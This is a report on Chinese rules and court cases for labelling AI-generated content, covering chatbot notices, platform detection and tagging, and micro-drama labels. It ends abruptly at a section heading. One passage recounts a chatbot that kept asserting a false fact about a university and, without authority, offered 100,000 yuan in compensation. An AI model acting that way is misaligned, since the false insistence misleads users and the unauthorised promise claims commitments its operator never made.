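The two messages are also useful to different people. Someone who types a question into DeepSeek already knows that software will answer, but may believe a fluent mistake, so a warning about errors is more useful to them than a statement of origin. Someone who finds the same answer in a social media post may not know that AI wrote it. A standing notice therefore states the origin mainly to people who already know it. Customer-service chats are an exception, because a customer may think that a person is replying.

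Section 5.3 of DeepSeek's terms gives a single label two purposes, to prevent confusion and to reduce the impact of inaccurate information. The label only identifies content as AI-generated, so it can reduce the impact of errors only if users conclude for themselves that an AI-generated answer may be wrong.

The companies' agreements contain much fuller warnings. Under DeepSeek's terms, output is for reference only and is not professional advice, and a human must review it before anyone uses it for important decisions about people, such as those on credit, employment or medical care. DeepSeek limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, though consumer rights that cannot be waived still apply. Tongyi's agreement tells users not to use output about a person for similar decisions. It also includes a long disclaimer for its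 health adviser, with instructions to call an ambulance or go to a hospital in an emergency.

### The Hangzhou ruling

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court considered how much such warnings protect a company when its chatbot gives a false answer. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), a report for the courts' newspaper, calls the case the first Chinese lawsuit over an AI "hallucination", a confident but false statement by a model.

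On 29 June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after Liang supplied admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

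The court dismissed the claim, holding that the offer of compensation was not binding. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot make a "declaration of intent", a statement by which someone takes on a legal obligation. Nor was the offer the company's own declaration, because the company had not used the model to convey any such decision and Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, said in a comment accompanying the report that the court also took account of explicit statements in the user agreement. A clause in the agreement can therefore help a company show that it is not bound by a chatbot's promises. DeepSeek's terms now state that no output constitutes the company's "legal declaration of intent".

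The false answer itself raised a different question. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the company was liable only if it had been at fault. One test of fault was whether it had warned users properly. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, sets out what the court expected:

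- The notice must explain that the content is AI-generated and may be inaccurate.
- It must be in a conspicuous position.
- For professional questions that involve personal or property safety, the company must also give a clear warning at the appropriate time and place.

The court thus expected both of the messages that products tend to combine, while the labelling rules require only one. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in prominent places in the interface, which the court considered sufficient.

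The ruling does not show that a notice alone would have protected the company. The court also relied on the company's efforts to improve accuracy, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before it answers. Liang proved neither a loss nor an effect on the choice of university, and either failure would probably have defeated the claim even if the company had displayed no warning. The judgment was not public in February 2026, according to CTILS, which cites the court's announcement. It is also a single first-instance decision, and neither side appealed.

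The court placed two limits on what a standing notice can excuse. Companies have a strict duty to review content that the law prohibits. Cheng described this as a duty to achieve a result, meaning that a company is at fault if its chatbot produces such content. For accuracy, companies only have to take reasonable measures.

The other limit concerns serious decisions, for which the Hangzhou court wanted an immediate warning. A user who describes chest pain to Tongyi's health adviser is unlikely to remember a clause in the agreement they accepted at registration. If the advice to call an ambulance appeared only there, it would probably not meet the court's test. The ruling also sets higher technical requirements for services in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship, so a better-placed warning alone would not be enough for them.

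### Users who publish what a chatbot wrote

The instruction to verify an answer matters more when the user publishes that answer. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user whose AI-generated videos falsely claimed that a deceased livestreaming host had depended on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured to stream for 15 hours a day. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the host's agency sued for damage to its reputation, and the court ordered an apology and compensation.

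The user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources. The court also held that people must check the truth of AI-generated material before they publish it. The presiding judge, Wu Jiao, said that using AI does not excuse anyone from responsibility for truthfulness and legality. On that reasoning, labelling the videos "AI-generated" would probably not have made the false claims lawful. The case concerned videos, not a chatbot's notice, but the same duty would apply to a defamatory paragraph copied from DeepSeek. A "Please verify" notice helps the company defend itself against its user, but gives the user no defence against a person harmed by the paragraph.

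### Promises by customer-service chatbots

Businesses have used the language of standing notices to avoid keeping promises. Zhong (2026), in *我国首个AI客服协同国标9月1日实施*, reports that an AI agent promised a refund to a food courier who had appealed against a fine. A human agent then withdrew the promise, saying that AI replies were "for reference only".

The China Consumers Association reported a rise in complaints about AI in the first half of 2026, according to Legal Daily's *AI与人工客服流转规则有“标”可依* (2026). In one common pattern, an AI agent made a clear promise about fees, discounts or after-sales service, and the customer bought something because of it. The business then refused to honour the promise on the grounds that AI answers did not represent its position or had no legal force.

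A national standard on cooperation between human and AI customer service, GB/T 47746-2026, came into force on 1 September 2026. TMTPost's *人工智能客户服务相关国标将实施* (2026) quotes Wu Yansong, who helped draft the standard, as saying that businesses cannot simply use such disclaimers as grounds for refusing to keep their promises. News reports have therefore linked the standard to a ban on disclaimers, but the evidence that it contains one is weak.

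The provisions that Legal Daily describes are mostly about reaching a human. A business should make the route to a human agent easy to find, transfer the conversation automatically after repeated failures, and not ask the customer to repeat information. None of the four main innovations that Wu listed for the newspaper concerns disclaimers. Wu also recommended that companies treat AI answers as part of their commitments, which suggests that the standard does not already require this. The standard is voluntary, so a business cannot be fined merely for departing from it, but regulators may refer to it when they apply consumer law, and courts may treat it as evidence of normal practice.

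Wu's position does not necessarily conflict with the Hangzhou ruling, since a court could enforce a promise made by a shop's AI agent and still reject Liang's claim. The company Liang sued had never decided to offer compensation for false answers. But a shop sets the prices and refund terms that its AI agent quotes, so a customer has better reason to treat the answer as the shop's own.

Zhong also mentions a seller on a second-hand platform whose AI agent sold a 1,000-yuan item for 400 yuan without asking. If every AI reply were binding, the seller would have to accept the loss, even if the platform's software had caused it. In *智能客服要“协同”有方*, a commentary in Legal Daily, Lin (2026) called on the authorities to define the respective responsibilities of service providers and businesses more clearly.

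### Whether one line is enough

The main advantage of a standing notice is that it does not depend on software to decide which answers need one, so a detector's mistake cannot leave an answer in the company's own app without a notice. It also costs very little. China had 602 million generative AI users by December 2025, according to China Daily, and a company can cover all of its own users with one line of interface text. The line is especially useful for written answers, which are hard to watermark. The advantage is smaller when another business builds an app on the company's model, because that business designs the interface and has to include the notice itself.

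Even a user who reads a chatbot's standing notice every time cannot tell from it which answer is wrong. The usual objection to such notices is that people stop noticing a line they see every day, though how quickly this happens has to be measured by experiment.

Suppose that 5 answers in 100 contain a serious error. If the chatbot puts a warning on all 100, each still has a 5% chance of containing one. If it instead puts a warning on only 20, including 4 of the 5 with errors, the chance is 20% for an answer with a warning and 1.25% for one without. The user then knows which answers most need checking. But one answer with an error has no warning, and the user may trust it more for that reason.

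A company can avoid this trade-off by keeping the standing notice and adding warnings to particular answers. Similarly, the Hangzhou court required immediate warnings on questions of safety. Qwen's chatbot also helps users by listing its sources below the answer when it searches the web. Tongyi's agreement acknowledges that such answers can still be wrong, but users can check them against the sources. Liang settled the argument about the campus in the same way, with a page from the university's website.

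## Notices on individual posts on Douyin, Xiaohongshu and other platforms

A standing notice works in a chatbot because every answer comes from a model. A social media feed mixes filmed and generated clips, so the platform has to decide for each post whether to show a notice. Since September 2025, the large Chinese platforms have asked uploaders to declare their use of AI and have used software to look for undeclared AI posts.

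### From upload to notice on Douyin

Douyin put two labelling functions into service on 1 September 2025, the day the Labelling Measures took effect, according to MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025). A year later the company described its system in a public announcement, Douyin's *抖音关于落实《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》一周年工作成效的公告* (2026). It works roughly as follows:

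1. The option to declare AI content is on the first page of the upload form, where Douyin moved it so that more creators would see it.
2. Software checks the upload for signals such as AI metadata. If it finds any, it suggests that the creator make a declaration.
3. If the creator still declares nothing, Douyin shows a pop-up reminder in some cases.
4. Douyin checks undeclared posts itself. It adds a visible notice if the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated or if its detection models suspect that it is.
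5. Viewers can report a post under the complaint category "not labelled as AI". Douyin adds a notice if it confirms the report.

Douyin also writes or updates the metadata of every AI post it identifies. When someone makes a video with Douyin's own AI tools and publishes it directly, the platform adds the visible label without waiting for the user to declare it. These videos are the easiest to label because the same company generates and hosts them.

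The company has also searched old posts for missing labels. Xiong writes in *The Label Mandate*, an essay on the Chinese rules, that the company sets internal teams against each other to improve its detectors, a practice it calls "red-blue confrontation". Douyin's announcement does not give the detectors' error rates or the share of AI posts that receive a notice.

Since May 2026 Douyin's rules have required creators to mark AI content with the words 内容由AI生成 ("content generated by AI"). This is more definite than the "may be" notice that the law prescribes when a platform has only the uploader's declaration. A viewer therefore can't tell whether Douyin's label is based on metadata or only on the uploader's word. The difference seldom matters, since few people have a reason to pass off their own footage as synthetic, but someone could repost a genuine video of an embarrassing event and declare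 it AI-generated to discredit it.

For posts that only the detectors have picked out, Douyin uses a cautionary tag, according to an AI-written summary on Caixin Global's site.

### Small print under a video

Xiong describes the notice on Douyin as a small, semi-transparent line in the lower left corner of the video. Kuaishou, a rival short-video app, puts its notice in the title bar beneath the video. Because the technical standard sets no minimum size for interface text, a platform can probably comply with a line that many people miss.

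Zhang Limei's *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？* (2026), a commentary published in Workers' Daily that October, described viewers who believed AI-generated videos despite their labels. Short-video accounts had shown a series of AI-generated boys, all called Xiao Hai, who wept about poverty and life with a single parent. Middle-aged and older viewers bought goods to help them, and some older people travelled alone by train to visit. The accounts had labelled the videos as the rules require, and some platforms had added a reminder to judge the content carefully.

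Zhang Limei gives two explanations: the words were small, and some viewers who noticed them did not know what they meant. A larger notice would help only with the first problem. An inexperienced viewer cannot tell from "Content generated by AI" that the boy does not exist, because the words could equally mean that someone used AI to edit a film of a real child. The commentary shows that labelled videos can deceive people, but not how often they do, because it does not estimate how many viewers understood the notice.

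Douyin no longer relies on labels alone for posts about local businesses. Its revised rules, which 紫牛新闻's *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范，倡导真人真实探店、真心分享、真诚种草* (2026) reported on 4 December, still require the words "content generated by AI". They also forbid creators to invent queues outside a restaurant or to have a virtual person review a shop that no one visited. A label alone wouldn't show someone choosing a restaurant whether the reviewer ate there. Creators may use AI to improve the lighting of real footage.

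### Practice on the other platforms

Xiaohongshu (Rednote) published a "three-step guide" to tagging AI posts in August 2025 and reserved the right to add tags itself, according to Caixin Global's summary. In February 2026 it announced that it would show unlabelled AI posts to fewer people (Dou, 2026, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*). Tencent's WeChat introduced its labelling features on the same day as Douyin, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s top social media platforms take steps to comply* (2025).

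Practice has changed since the launch, so the date of each observation matters:

| Platform | Date | Observation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin | 1 September 2025 | Two labelling functions in service | MLex |
| Douyin | 31 August 2026 | Declaration on first upload page; pop-ups for some undeclared posts | Douyin |
| Xiaohongshu | August 2025 | Three-step guide for uploaders | Caixin Global |
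| Xiaohongshu | 13 February 2026 | Reduced reach for unlabelled AI posts | Dou |
| WeChat | 1 September 2025 | New labelling features | SiliconANGLE |
| Kuaishou | Early to mid-2026 | Notice in the title bar beneath the video | Xiong |
| Weibo | Mid-2026 | Users complain of AI flags on their own writing | OCPL |
| Bilibili | January 2026 | Removal of more than 700 AI-altered videos | Xiong |

Bilibili removed those videos during a broadcasting regulator's campaign against AI-altered versions of classic dramas and historical subjects. The campaign concerned what the videos showed, so Bilibili would probably have removed them even if they had been correctly labeled.

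Most penalties for leaving out a label come from the platforms' own terms. Article 6 of the Labelling Measures does not require a platform to punish the uploader. Xiaohongshu warns that it may suspend or ban accounts for repeated or severe violations, according to OCPL. Under Douyin's rules for local businesses, penalties include a warning, reduced reach, making the post visible only to its author, loss of credit points, and limits on posting and promotion.

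### Seedance 2.0 and Xiaohongshu's response

In February 2026, users of ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0 posted large numbers of clips on social media that closely resembled real footage. Many showed public figures or characters from films and television without permission. Press reports collected in the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* describe a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, reportedly made from a two-line prompt. Other clips showed the Japanese prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, with the superhero Ultraman, and unauthorised versions of Detective Conan, Spider-Man and characters from *Star Wars*.

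Film companies and governments objected within days. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large American studios, told ByteDance to stop infringing copyright, and Disney sent the company a legal demand. The Japanese government began an inquiry.

ByteDance responded by restricting the generator. According to Dou, the Seedance team announced on 10 February that it had suspended the use of real images and videos as reference material. By 16 February, the service was rejecting both real faces as references and requests for protected characters, according to press reports collected by the OECD.

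After users posted clips made with another company's generator, Xiaohongshu announced on 13 February that it would limit the distribution of AI content that uploaders had not labelled. It said some unlabelled posts had infringed the rights of public figures and damaged trust among users. The timing also suggests official pressure, since the CAC had announced a day earlier that it had investigated more than 13,420 accounts over deceptive unlabelled AI content.

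Reduced reach suits the second reason better than the first. A viewer who knows a clip is synthetic is less likely to be deceived, but an actor whose face appears in it without permission has the same complaint with or without a label. ByteDance's suspension addressed the actor's problem more directly, at least for new videos made with Seedance.

The change gave uploaders a stronger reason to declare AI use. If uploaders who hide it risk only the notice they would have received for declaring it, they have nothing to lose. When the platform also cuts the audience of undeclared posts, they risk losing viewers, and the expected loss depends on the chance of detection. For example, if the platform finds half of undeclared AI posts and cuts their audience by 80%, hiding AI use reduces the audience by an average of 40%. An uploader who expects a visible label to put off more than 40% of viewers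 would still do better not to declare.

OCPL attributes Xiaohongshu's strictness to commercial interest. The app depends on people trusting recommendations from other people, and accounts run entirely by AI threaten that trust. From January to April 2026, Xiaohongshu dealt with more than a million cases of AI misconduct, over 800,000 of which involved AI-managed accounts. A platform that earns money from total traffic may have less reason to act.

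### AI posts without a notice

Independent checks in 2026 found that many AI videos still had no notice. According to OCPL, a researcher at the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos on Xiaohongshu in February and reported that real images with AI edits were especially difficult. In early June, after the CAC had begun another campaign, OCPL itself found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Xiaohongshu and WeChat's video channels.

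Neither check used a stated sample, so they can't provide a failure rate. They also count only videos that a person could recognise as synthetic, so they are most likely to miss the most convincing ones, for which a notice matters most.

The platforms' own totals are no better as a measure of success. Xiaohongshu removed or otherwise dealt with nearly 150,000 AI-generated fake posts from January to April 2026. It receives over 9 million posts a day, or more than a billion over that period, so these fakes were about 0.014% of the total. That share could be low because fakes are rare or because the platform missed most of them.

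Douyin published larger numbers in October. In about a month it acted against 1.135 million videos and 507,000 accounts, according to an announcement reprinted in Economic Daily's *抖音公告：加大打击力度！* (2026). It targeted marketing accounts that used AI for purposes such as faking blessings from "miracle doctors", impersonating celebrities and mass-copying popular videos. Some of those videos may have had correct labels, so the total does not measure how many lacked them.

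Detectors have particular trouble with partly synthetic images. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% on real images partly edited with AI. If the test had equal numbers of real and edited images, guessing would score 50%. OCPL also cites accuracy drops of up to 40 percentage points on images from generators missing from a detector's training data. A platform's detectors can therefore become less accurate when users move to a new generator such as Seedance 2.0.

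### How many notices would be wrong?

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false flags when most posts are human-made. Suppose users publish one million posts, 10% of them AI-generated, and a detector finds 80% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures are illustrative, and no platform has reported them.

The detector finds 80,000 of the 100,000 AI posts. It also flags 2% of the 900,000 human-made posts, or 18,000. The platform therefore issues 98,000 notices, and 18,000 of them, about 18%, are wrong. This share is much higher than the 2% error rate because it is measured against the 98,000 flagged posts rather than all 900,000 human-made posts.

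Two changes to the assumptions show what the platform can and cannot control:

| Assumption | AI posts found | AI posts missed | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 80,000 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 18% |
| Stricter threshold: finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 60,000 | 40,000 | 4,500 | 7% |
| Half of AI posts already identified by metadata or declaration | 40,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 | 31% |

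With the stricter threshold, the platform avoids putting notices on posts by 13,500 human creators but leaves another 20,000 AI posts without one. Article 6 lets each platform choose its threshold.

In the last row, more generators write metadata and more uploaders make declarations, so the detector has fewer AI posts left to find. It still wrongly flags 18,000 of the 900,000 human-made posts, and these mistakes make up a larger share of its flags. Better compliance by generators and uploaders thus makes suspected notices less reliable, even though viewers receive more correct notices overall. This supports the law's use of the weakest wording for detector results.

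Under the original assumptions, Xiaohongshu's 9 million posts a day would lead to 162,000 false flags daily. The company told users it has a "huge" group of human reviewers, but a reviewer looking at a short text may have no better evidence than the software did.

Platforms sometimes flag human-made work as AI-generated, although no one has published an error rate. Users of Xiaohongshu and Weibo complain that the platforms flagged text they had written themselves in the style of popular templates, according to OCPL. Digital artists have had the same problem often enough that some now livestream their drawing to prove that a person did it.

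### Tang's hidden answer

A user surnamed Tang took such a dispute to the Beijing Internet Court. Tang had posted a little over 200 characters of advice on a platform, saying that a holiday job brings in little money but gives you a new outlook, and that a long holiday is the best time to learn to drive. The platform decided that the post contained unlabelled AI content, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. After an unsuccessful appeal to the platform, Tang sued for breach of contract, asking that the platform reverse both measures and delete the record of the violation.

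The court found for Tang. Its reasons appear in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), the Beijing Internet Court's collection of eight AI cases. The court accepted that the platform could look for AI content and act on it. A community notice requiring users to label such content formed part of the contract. The court held that a user who disputes a flag should normally offer some initial evidence of human authorship, such as drafts or source files.

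Tang had no drafts, because people usually type a short answer straight into the website. The court considered it unreasonable to demand them. The platform controlled the detection tool and had judged the result, so it had to prove or explain its conclusion.

The platform managed neither. It submitted the registration documents for its algorithm, but the court could not establish that they were relevant to the dispute. The platform's human reviewers had looked for "very obvious" signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unpersuasive. Under that test, plain advice about driving lessons would look AI-generated even if a person had written it.

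The platform also argued that its methods were technical secrets. The court did not accept secrecy as a sufficient reason for giving no explanation, according to the Beijing Internet Court's *平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), a later summary of the case. A platform should explain in terms that users can understand how its algorithm works and what they can do about a mistake. The judge Zhang Qian said in a television interview, CCTV News's *AI乱象治理 要“打假”也要能“辨真”* (2025), that the platform has to explain the part of the algorithm that bears on the disputed post, but does not have to disclose the whole algorithm or any technical secrets.

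The court ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the record. The platform appealed but withdrew the appeal, so the judgment stands. The court did not decide whether Tang or an AI system wrote the text, according to CCTV News. Tang won because the platform had punished Tang without showing a factual basis.

The ruling leaves open how good an explanation must be. A platform could disclose the detector's score and its error rate on similar texts, which would give the user something specific to dispute. But under the assumptions above, almost one in five flags from a detector with a 2% false-flag rate would still be wrong, so a court that accepted the score alone would uphold many penalties against people who had done nothing wrong.

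The ruling's legal force is also limited. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* notes that "typical cases" guide courts without binding them. The court decided this one before the Labelling Measures took effect and relied on the contract. The Measures have no rules on remedies. The law-journal article *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* criticises this omission and calls for clear principles on handling wrong labels.

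Douyin's anniversary announcement similarly describes how viewers can report a missing label but not how creators can have a wrong one removed, though Douyin may offer a way to do this elsewhere.

Tang's case involved a hidden post and a ban on posting, both of which a court can reverse. A mistaken notice telling viewers that the platform suspects AI is a milder measure, and the court did not consider whether a user can demand an explanation for that alone. Such a notice can still harm an illustrator who sells hand-drawn work, but the illustrator can keep layered source files, the kind of evidence the court normally expects. Someone who types a short answer into a website, as Tang did, has to rely on the platform to explain its decision.

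## Compulsory tags for short videos and micro-dramas

Article 6 of the Labelling Measures requires platforms to remind uploaders to declare AI content, but uploaders can still publish without declaring it. In May 2026 the CAC began requiring uploaders of short videos to choose a description from a fixed list before the video goes online. One of the options is "contains AI-generated content".

The order affects almost all internet users in China. In *标签“亮身份” 治理“见实效”* (2026), Zhang Yu, a commentator for the Shanxi provincial broadcaster, cites a figure of 1.074 billion short-video users in December 2025 and presents the tags as an extension of the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Labelling Measures.

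### From a clean-up campaign to a national order

The tags also grew out of a campaign against staged videos presented as real life. Between January and 12 May 2026, the authorities removed more than 520,000 fake, misleading or hard-to-verify short videos, penalised over 68,000 accounts and issued 54 notices, according to Yicai Global (2026).

In March the CAC began a trial on 12 platforms: Douyin, Kuaishou, Tencent, Xiaohongshu, Bilibili, Weibo, Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Alipay, Meituan and Baidu. Several are better known for shopping, payments or food delivery but also carry short videos.

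The CAC announced its wider plan on 21 March. According to Yang (2026), in *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, the regulator complained that platforms labelled content inconsistently, leaving invented stories, staged marketing and AI-generated clips unmarked. Six of the platforms had already started working through their old videos. They had removed more than 37,000, penalised over 3,400 accounts and added suitable labels to about 600,000 videos.

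The nationwide order followed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling* (2026). It requires platforms to offer a standard set of tags, make choosing a tag compulsory before publication, and check the results, according to China Daily's *短视频内容标注* (2026). As part of these checks, platforms must review new videos more closely and work through their archives in batches, adding or correcting tags and warning the people who posted the videos.

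None of these tasks concerns the size or timing of a label, so the figures Zhang Xiaowen gave in June ("3 seconds" and "5% of the picture's width") are more likely a loose paraphrase of the national standard than a new rule.

### The six tags

Every platform must offer the same six options:

- 含有虚构演绎内容 ("contains fictional or dramatised content")
- 含有AI生成内容 ("contains AI-generated content")
- 含有营销信息 ("contains marketing information")
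- 内容为转载 ("content is reposted")
- 内容为个人观点 ("content is personal opinion")
- 无需标注 ("no label needed")

The last option, "no label needed", is for videos that record real life. Viewers never see it, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026). A clip may therefore have no tag because its creator chose this option, because it is old and the platform has not yet reviewed it, or because the platform does not enforce the choice.

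Platforms can add their own optional tags. Kuaishou offers two, one warning against imitating dangerous behaviour and one about disturbing content, and Weibo offers four.

Uploaders must choose one of the compulsory tags, which sets these tags apart from the confirmed, possible and suspected notices. Article 10 of the Measures already obliged people to declare AI content, but someone who skipped the declaration could claim to have overlooked it. An uploader who picks "no label needed" for a synthetic video has made a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission. Liu Xiaochun, who directs an internet law centre at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for graded penalties for deliberately false tags.

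However, uploaders can still pass off an AI clip as real footage by choosing a false tag, which takes one extra tap. The platform must then rely on metadata and detection again. The change should most affect people who had nothing to hide but did not bother to label their videos.

Unlike a possible notice, which says that content "may be" AI-generated, the tag states that the video contains AI-generated content. It doesn't indicate how much, so the same tag fits a film of a real street with one synthetic shot and a film that is entirely synthetic.

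### Videos that fit more than one tag

An advertisement made with AI fits both the AI tag and the marketing tag, and an AI-made drama fits both the AI and fiction tags. The CAC's published wording is unclear about whether such a video can carry two tags. It requires the uploader to choose "one item" (一项) from the list, which could mean exactly one or at least one, and individual platforms may have built their forms differently.

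If a form accepts only one tag, uploaders can pick whichever accurate tag harms them least. For example, someone who uses AI to make a clip praising a face cream might choose "marketing" because "AI-generated" might put off more buyers than "marketing" would. The AI duties still apply, so if the file has an intact "AIGC" entry, viewers should also see a confirmed notice. Otherwise, they learn that AI was used only if the uploader declares it separately or the platform detects it.

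Under at least one platform's own rules, the marketing tag alone is not enough for an AI-made advertisement. In August 2026 an unnamed short-video platform began requiring creators to add an AI label whenever they use AI in a video that sells goods, according to *AI带货须亮明“身份”* (2026), an article reposted on Sina. The AI content must also match the actual product, and the platform limits the distribution of videos that lack the label.

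China National Radio's *AI探店视频制作成本低廉* (2026) describes AI-made restaurant reviews that had both a notice of AI generation and a link for buying the meal. A sales link is not the compulsory marketing tag, though, so these videos do not prove that an uploader can select both the AI notice and the marketing tag.

### CCTV's test of the upload forms

Nearly a month after the order, reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV tried to publish videos on the 12 trial platforms. Ten required the reporters to choose one of the six tags. JD.com and Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform, did not show the tags and let them publish with one tap, according to CCTV News's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026).

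Both companies had been in the trial since March, giving them more time to prepare than almost anyone else. They may have been waiting for a later deadline. CCTV published its results on 6 June, and according to Zhang Xiaowen's commentary, the major platforms put the requirements fully into effect on 14 June. The test does not show whether the two companies complied by then.

Ten of the 12 platforms passed CCTV's test, a good result for a new rule. The national rate is probably lower, because the CAC had worked directly with these platforms for months, and the order also covers many smaller services that had no such help. CCTV tested only whether the form demanded an answer. To find out whether platforms check the answers, the reporters would have had to upload AI-generated clips under "no label needed" and see which platforms corrected the tag.

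### The July figures

The first enforcement results came on 10 July. In nearly two months, the major platforms had removed more than 241,000 short videos for breaking the tagging rules and acted against over 21,000 accounts. They had also corrected or added tags more than 1.275 million times. The Cyberspace Administration of China said local regulators had summoned some small and medium-sized platforms that did not apply the order strictly, but it did not name the platforms.

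Platforms corrected about five tags for every video they removed. Together, the major platforms made roughly 22,000 corrections a day, while Xiaohongshu alone receives 9 million posts of all kinds each day. The number of corrections may be low because most uploaders chose the right tag, or because the platforms checked only a small part of what they host. The CAC did not publish the number of videos reviewed, which would help to separate these explanations.

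The totals combine all the tags and include no separate figure for AI, so they don't measure how well AI labelling works. The published examples all concern people who presented fiction as fact. Some accounts showed a "disabled wife" who was pregnant again, or a single father delivering takeaway meals with a child in tow. Others acted out quarrels between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, or invented a Bentley driver who rescued a stranded wedding couple. The regulator silenced or closed the accounts for leaving out a tag and did not mention AI in any of these cases. Some of the scenes could have been AI-generated, but actors could have filmed all of them with a phone.

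It makes little difference to a viewer moved to send money to a fictional family whether actors or software produced the scene. A scheme that covers both staged and AI-generated videos has an advantage over the Labelling Measures, which require no notice on a staged video shot with an ordinary camera.

### Restaurant reviews without a visit

Both tags fall short for videos about local businesses. In a *tandian* ("shop visit") video, a presenter eats at a restaurant and gives an opinion. China National Radio described AI versions in which a digital presenter sits at a table and swallows, with sauce at the corner of the mouth. Sellers of these methods claim that four photographs of the premises are enough to make such a video. A salesperson told the station that one person could make 50 videos a day without filming or editing.

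Zhao Ting, the co-founder of a restaurant company, said that using AI cost two-thirds less than hiring a presenter. A single AI video draws fewer views than a good presenter's, but the company can reach more people by posting ten videos from ten accounts. It tried generating everything, including the food and premises, but stopped because customers were easily misled and such videos violated a platform's updated rules. It also uses digital presenters with real photographs, and films real presenters on site, using AI for editing and voice-over.

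Many of the AI videos carried a notice. Ren Chao, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told the station that the duty to label and the duty to be truthful are independent of each other. A video that promotes a business is an advertisement, and if it misleads customers about an experience nobody had, neither the words "generated by AI" nor the marketing tag excuses it. Customers can read both tags and still not know whether the noodles look the way they do in the video.

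Douyin's revised rules for local businesses, published in December 2026, therefore regulate the footage as well as the label. Besides banning invented queues and virtual reviewers, they require group-buying videos in certain trades to base their depiction of the goods, the setting and the results of the service on real footage. 紫牛新闻 lists the trades, which include restaurants, hotels, leisure attractions, massage, beauty, repairs and housekeeping. Creators may not use AI to enlarge a portion or to attract viewers with sensational images unrelated to the product. A new chapter gives examples of violations and explains how to correct them.

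The requirement for real footage applies only "in principle", so Douyin can make exceptions. It is also harder to enforce than a labelling requirement. Software can check whether a notice is present, but someone needs to know what a restaurant serves to judge whether a video makes a bowl of soup look larger than it is.

### A notice in every episode

Micro-dramas are serials with very short episodes, usually made for viewing on a phone. The first regulation specifically for them, the Administrative Measures for the Development of Micro-Dramas, took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers series with episodes under 20 minutes. Wu (2026) reports in *From wild growth to tech-driven growth in China’s AI short drama industry* that AI-generated series must display a prominent AI label in every episode.

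The National Radio and Television Administration had proposed the per-episode label in its draft. In the draft, the agency also told production companies and distributors to follow the existing rules on AI content, according to Jiemian's *China proposes AI-labeling requirement for short-form dramas*. The new label therefore adds to the Labelling Measures instead of replacing them. Repeating the label makes sense because people often start a series partway through, and someone who comes across episode 30 in a feed would miss a notice that appeared only in episode 1.

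The "Taihua" mark, introduced on the same day for a special category of licensed micro-dramas, is harder to overlook. According to TechNode, it appears for three seconds at the start of each episode and then stays in the upper right corner until the end. By contrast, GB 45438-2025 lets a video's AI label disappear after two seconds. Producers and platforms can evidently keep a small mark on screen throughout an episode when required.

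### When most items carry the label

The industry released 367,000 micro-dramas in the first half of 2026, and more than 74% of them were AI-generated, according to Wu. That is about 1,500 new AI dramas a day. AI has cut the cost of a series from as much as several hundred thousand yuan to a few thousand, so the share could well rise further.

An AI label is less informative when most videos have one. In a feed where 10% of videos are AI-generated, an accurate label raises the chance that a given video is AI-generated from 10% to 100%. Among new micro-dramas, it raises the chance only from 74% to 100%. A missing label is now more informative there, since it would identify the 26% of series made in other ways.

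But a missing label reliably indicates that an item is not AI-generated only if nearly all AI productions carry one. The table gives the share of *unlabelled* items that are AI-generated, assuming that some AI items have no label and that nobody labels other items by mistake. The rates in the first column are illustrative.

| AI items without a label | Feed with 10% AI | Micro-dramas with 74% AI |
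|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% |
| 30% | 3% | 46% |

In the second row, 740 of 1,000 new micro-dramas are AI-generated, and 74 of those lack a label. The other 260 series are also unlabelled, so 74 of the 334 unlabelled series, or 22%, are AI-generated. In the feed with 10% AI, the same failure rate leaves 10 AI videos among 910 unlabelled ones, or about 1%. A level of compliance that works well on an ordinary feed would therefore leave micro-drama viewers unable to assume that an unlabelled series is not AI-generated.

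The 74% is a share of releases, not of viewing time. If audiences mostly watch a few hits with human actors, a typical viewer sees the label less often than these figures suggest. Viewers also know that a drama is fiction, so an unlabelled AI-generated drama is less likely to deceive them about the world than a fake charity appeal is. They may still care whether the actors are real, and so may an actor whose face a producer has copied.

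Regulators could instead have producers mark series made with human actors, since these are now the minority. Producers have a reason to omit an AI label if they expect it to put viewers off, but makers of AI dramas would have a reason to forge a "human actors" mark if viewers came to value it.

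## The action against ByteDance and the enforcement record

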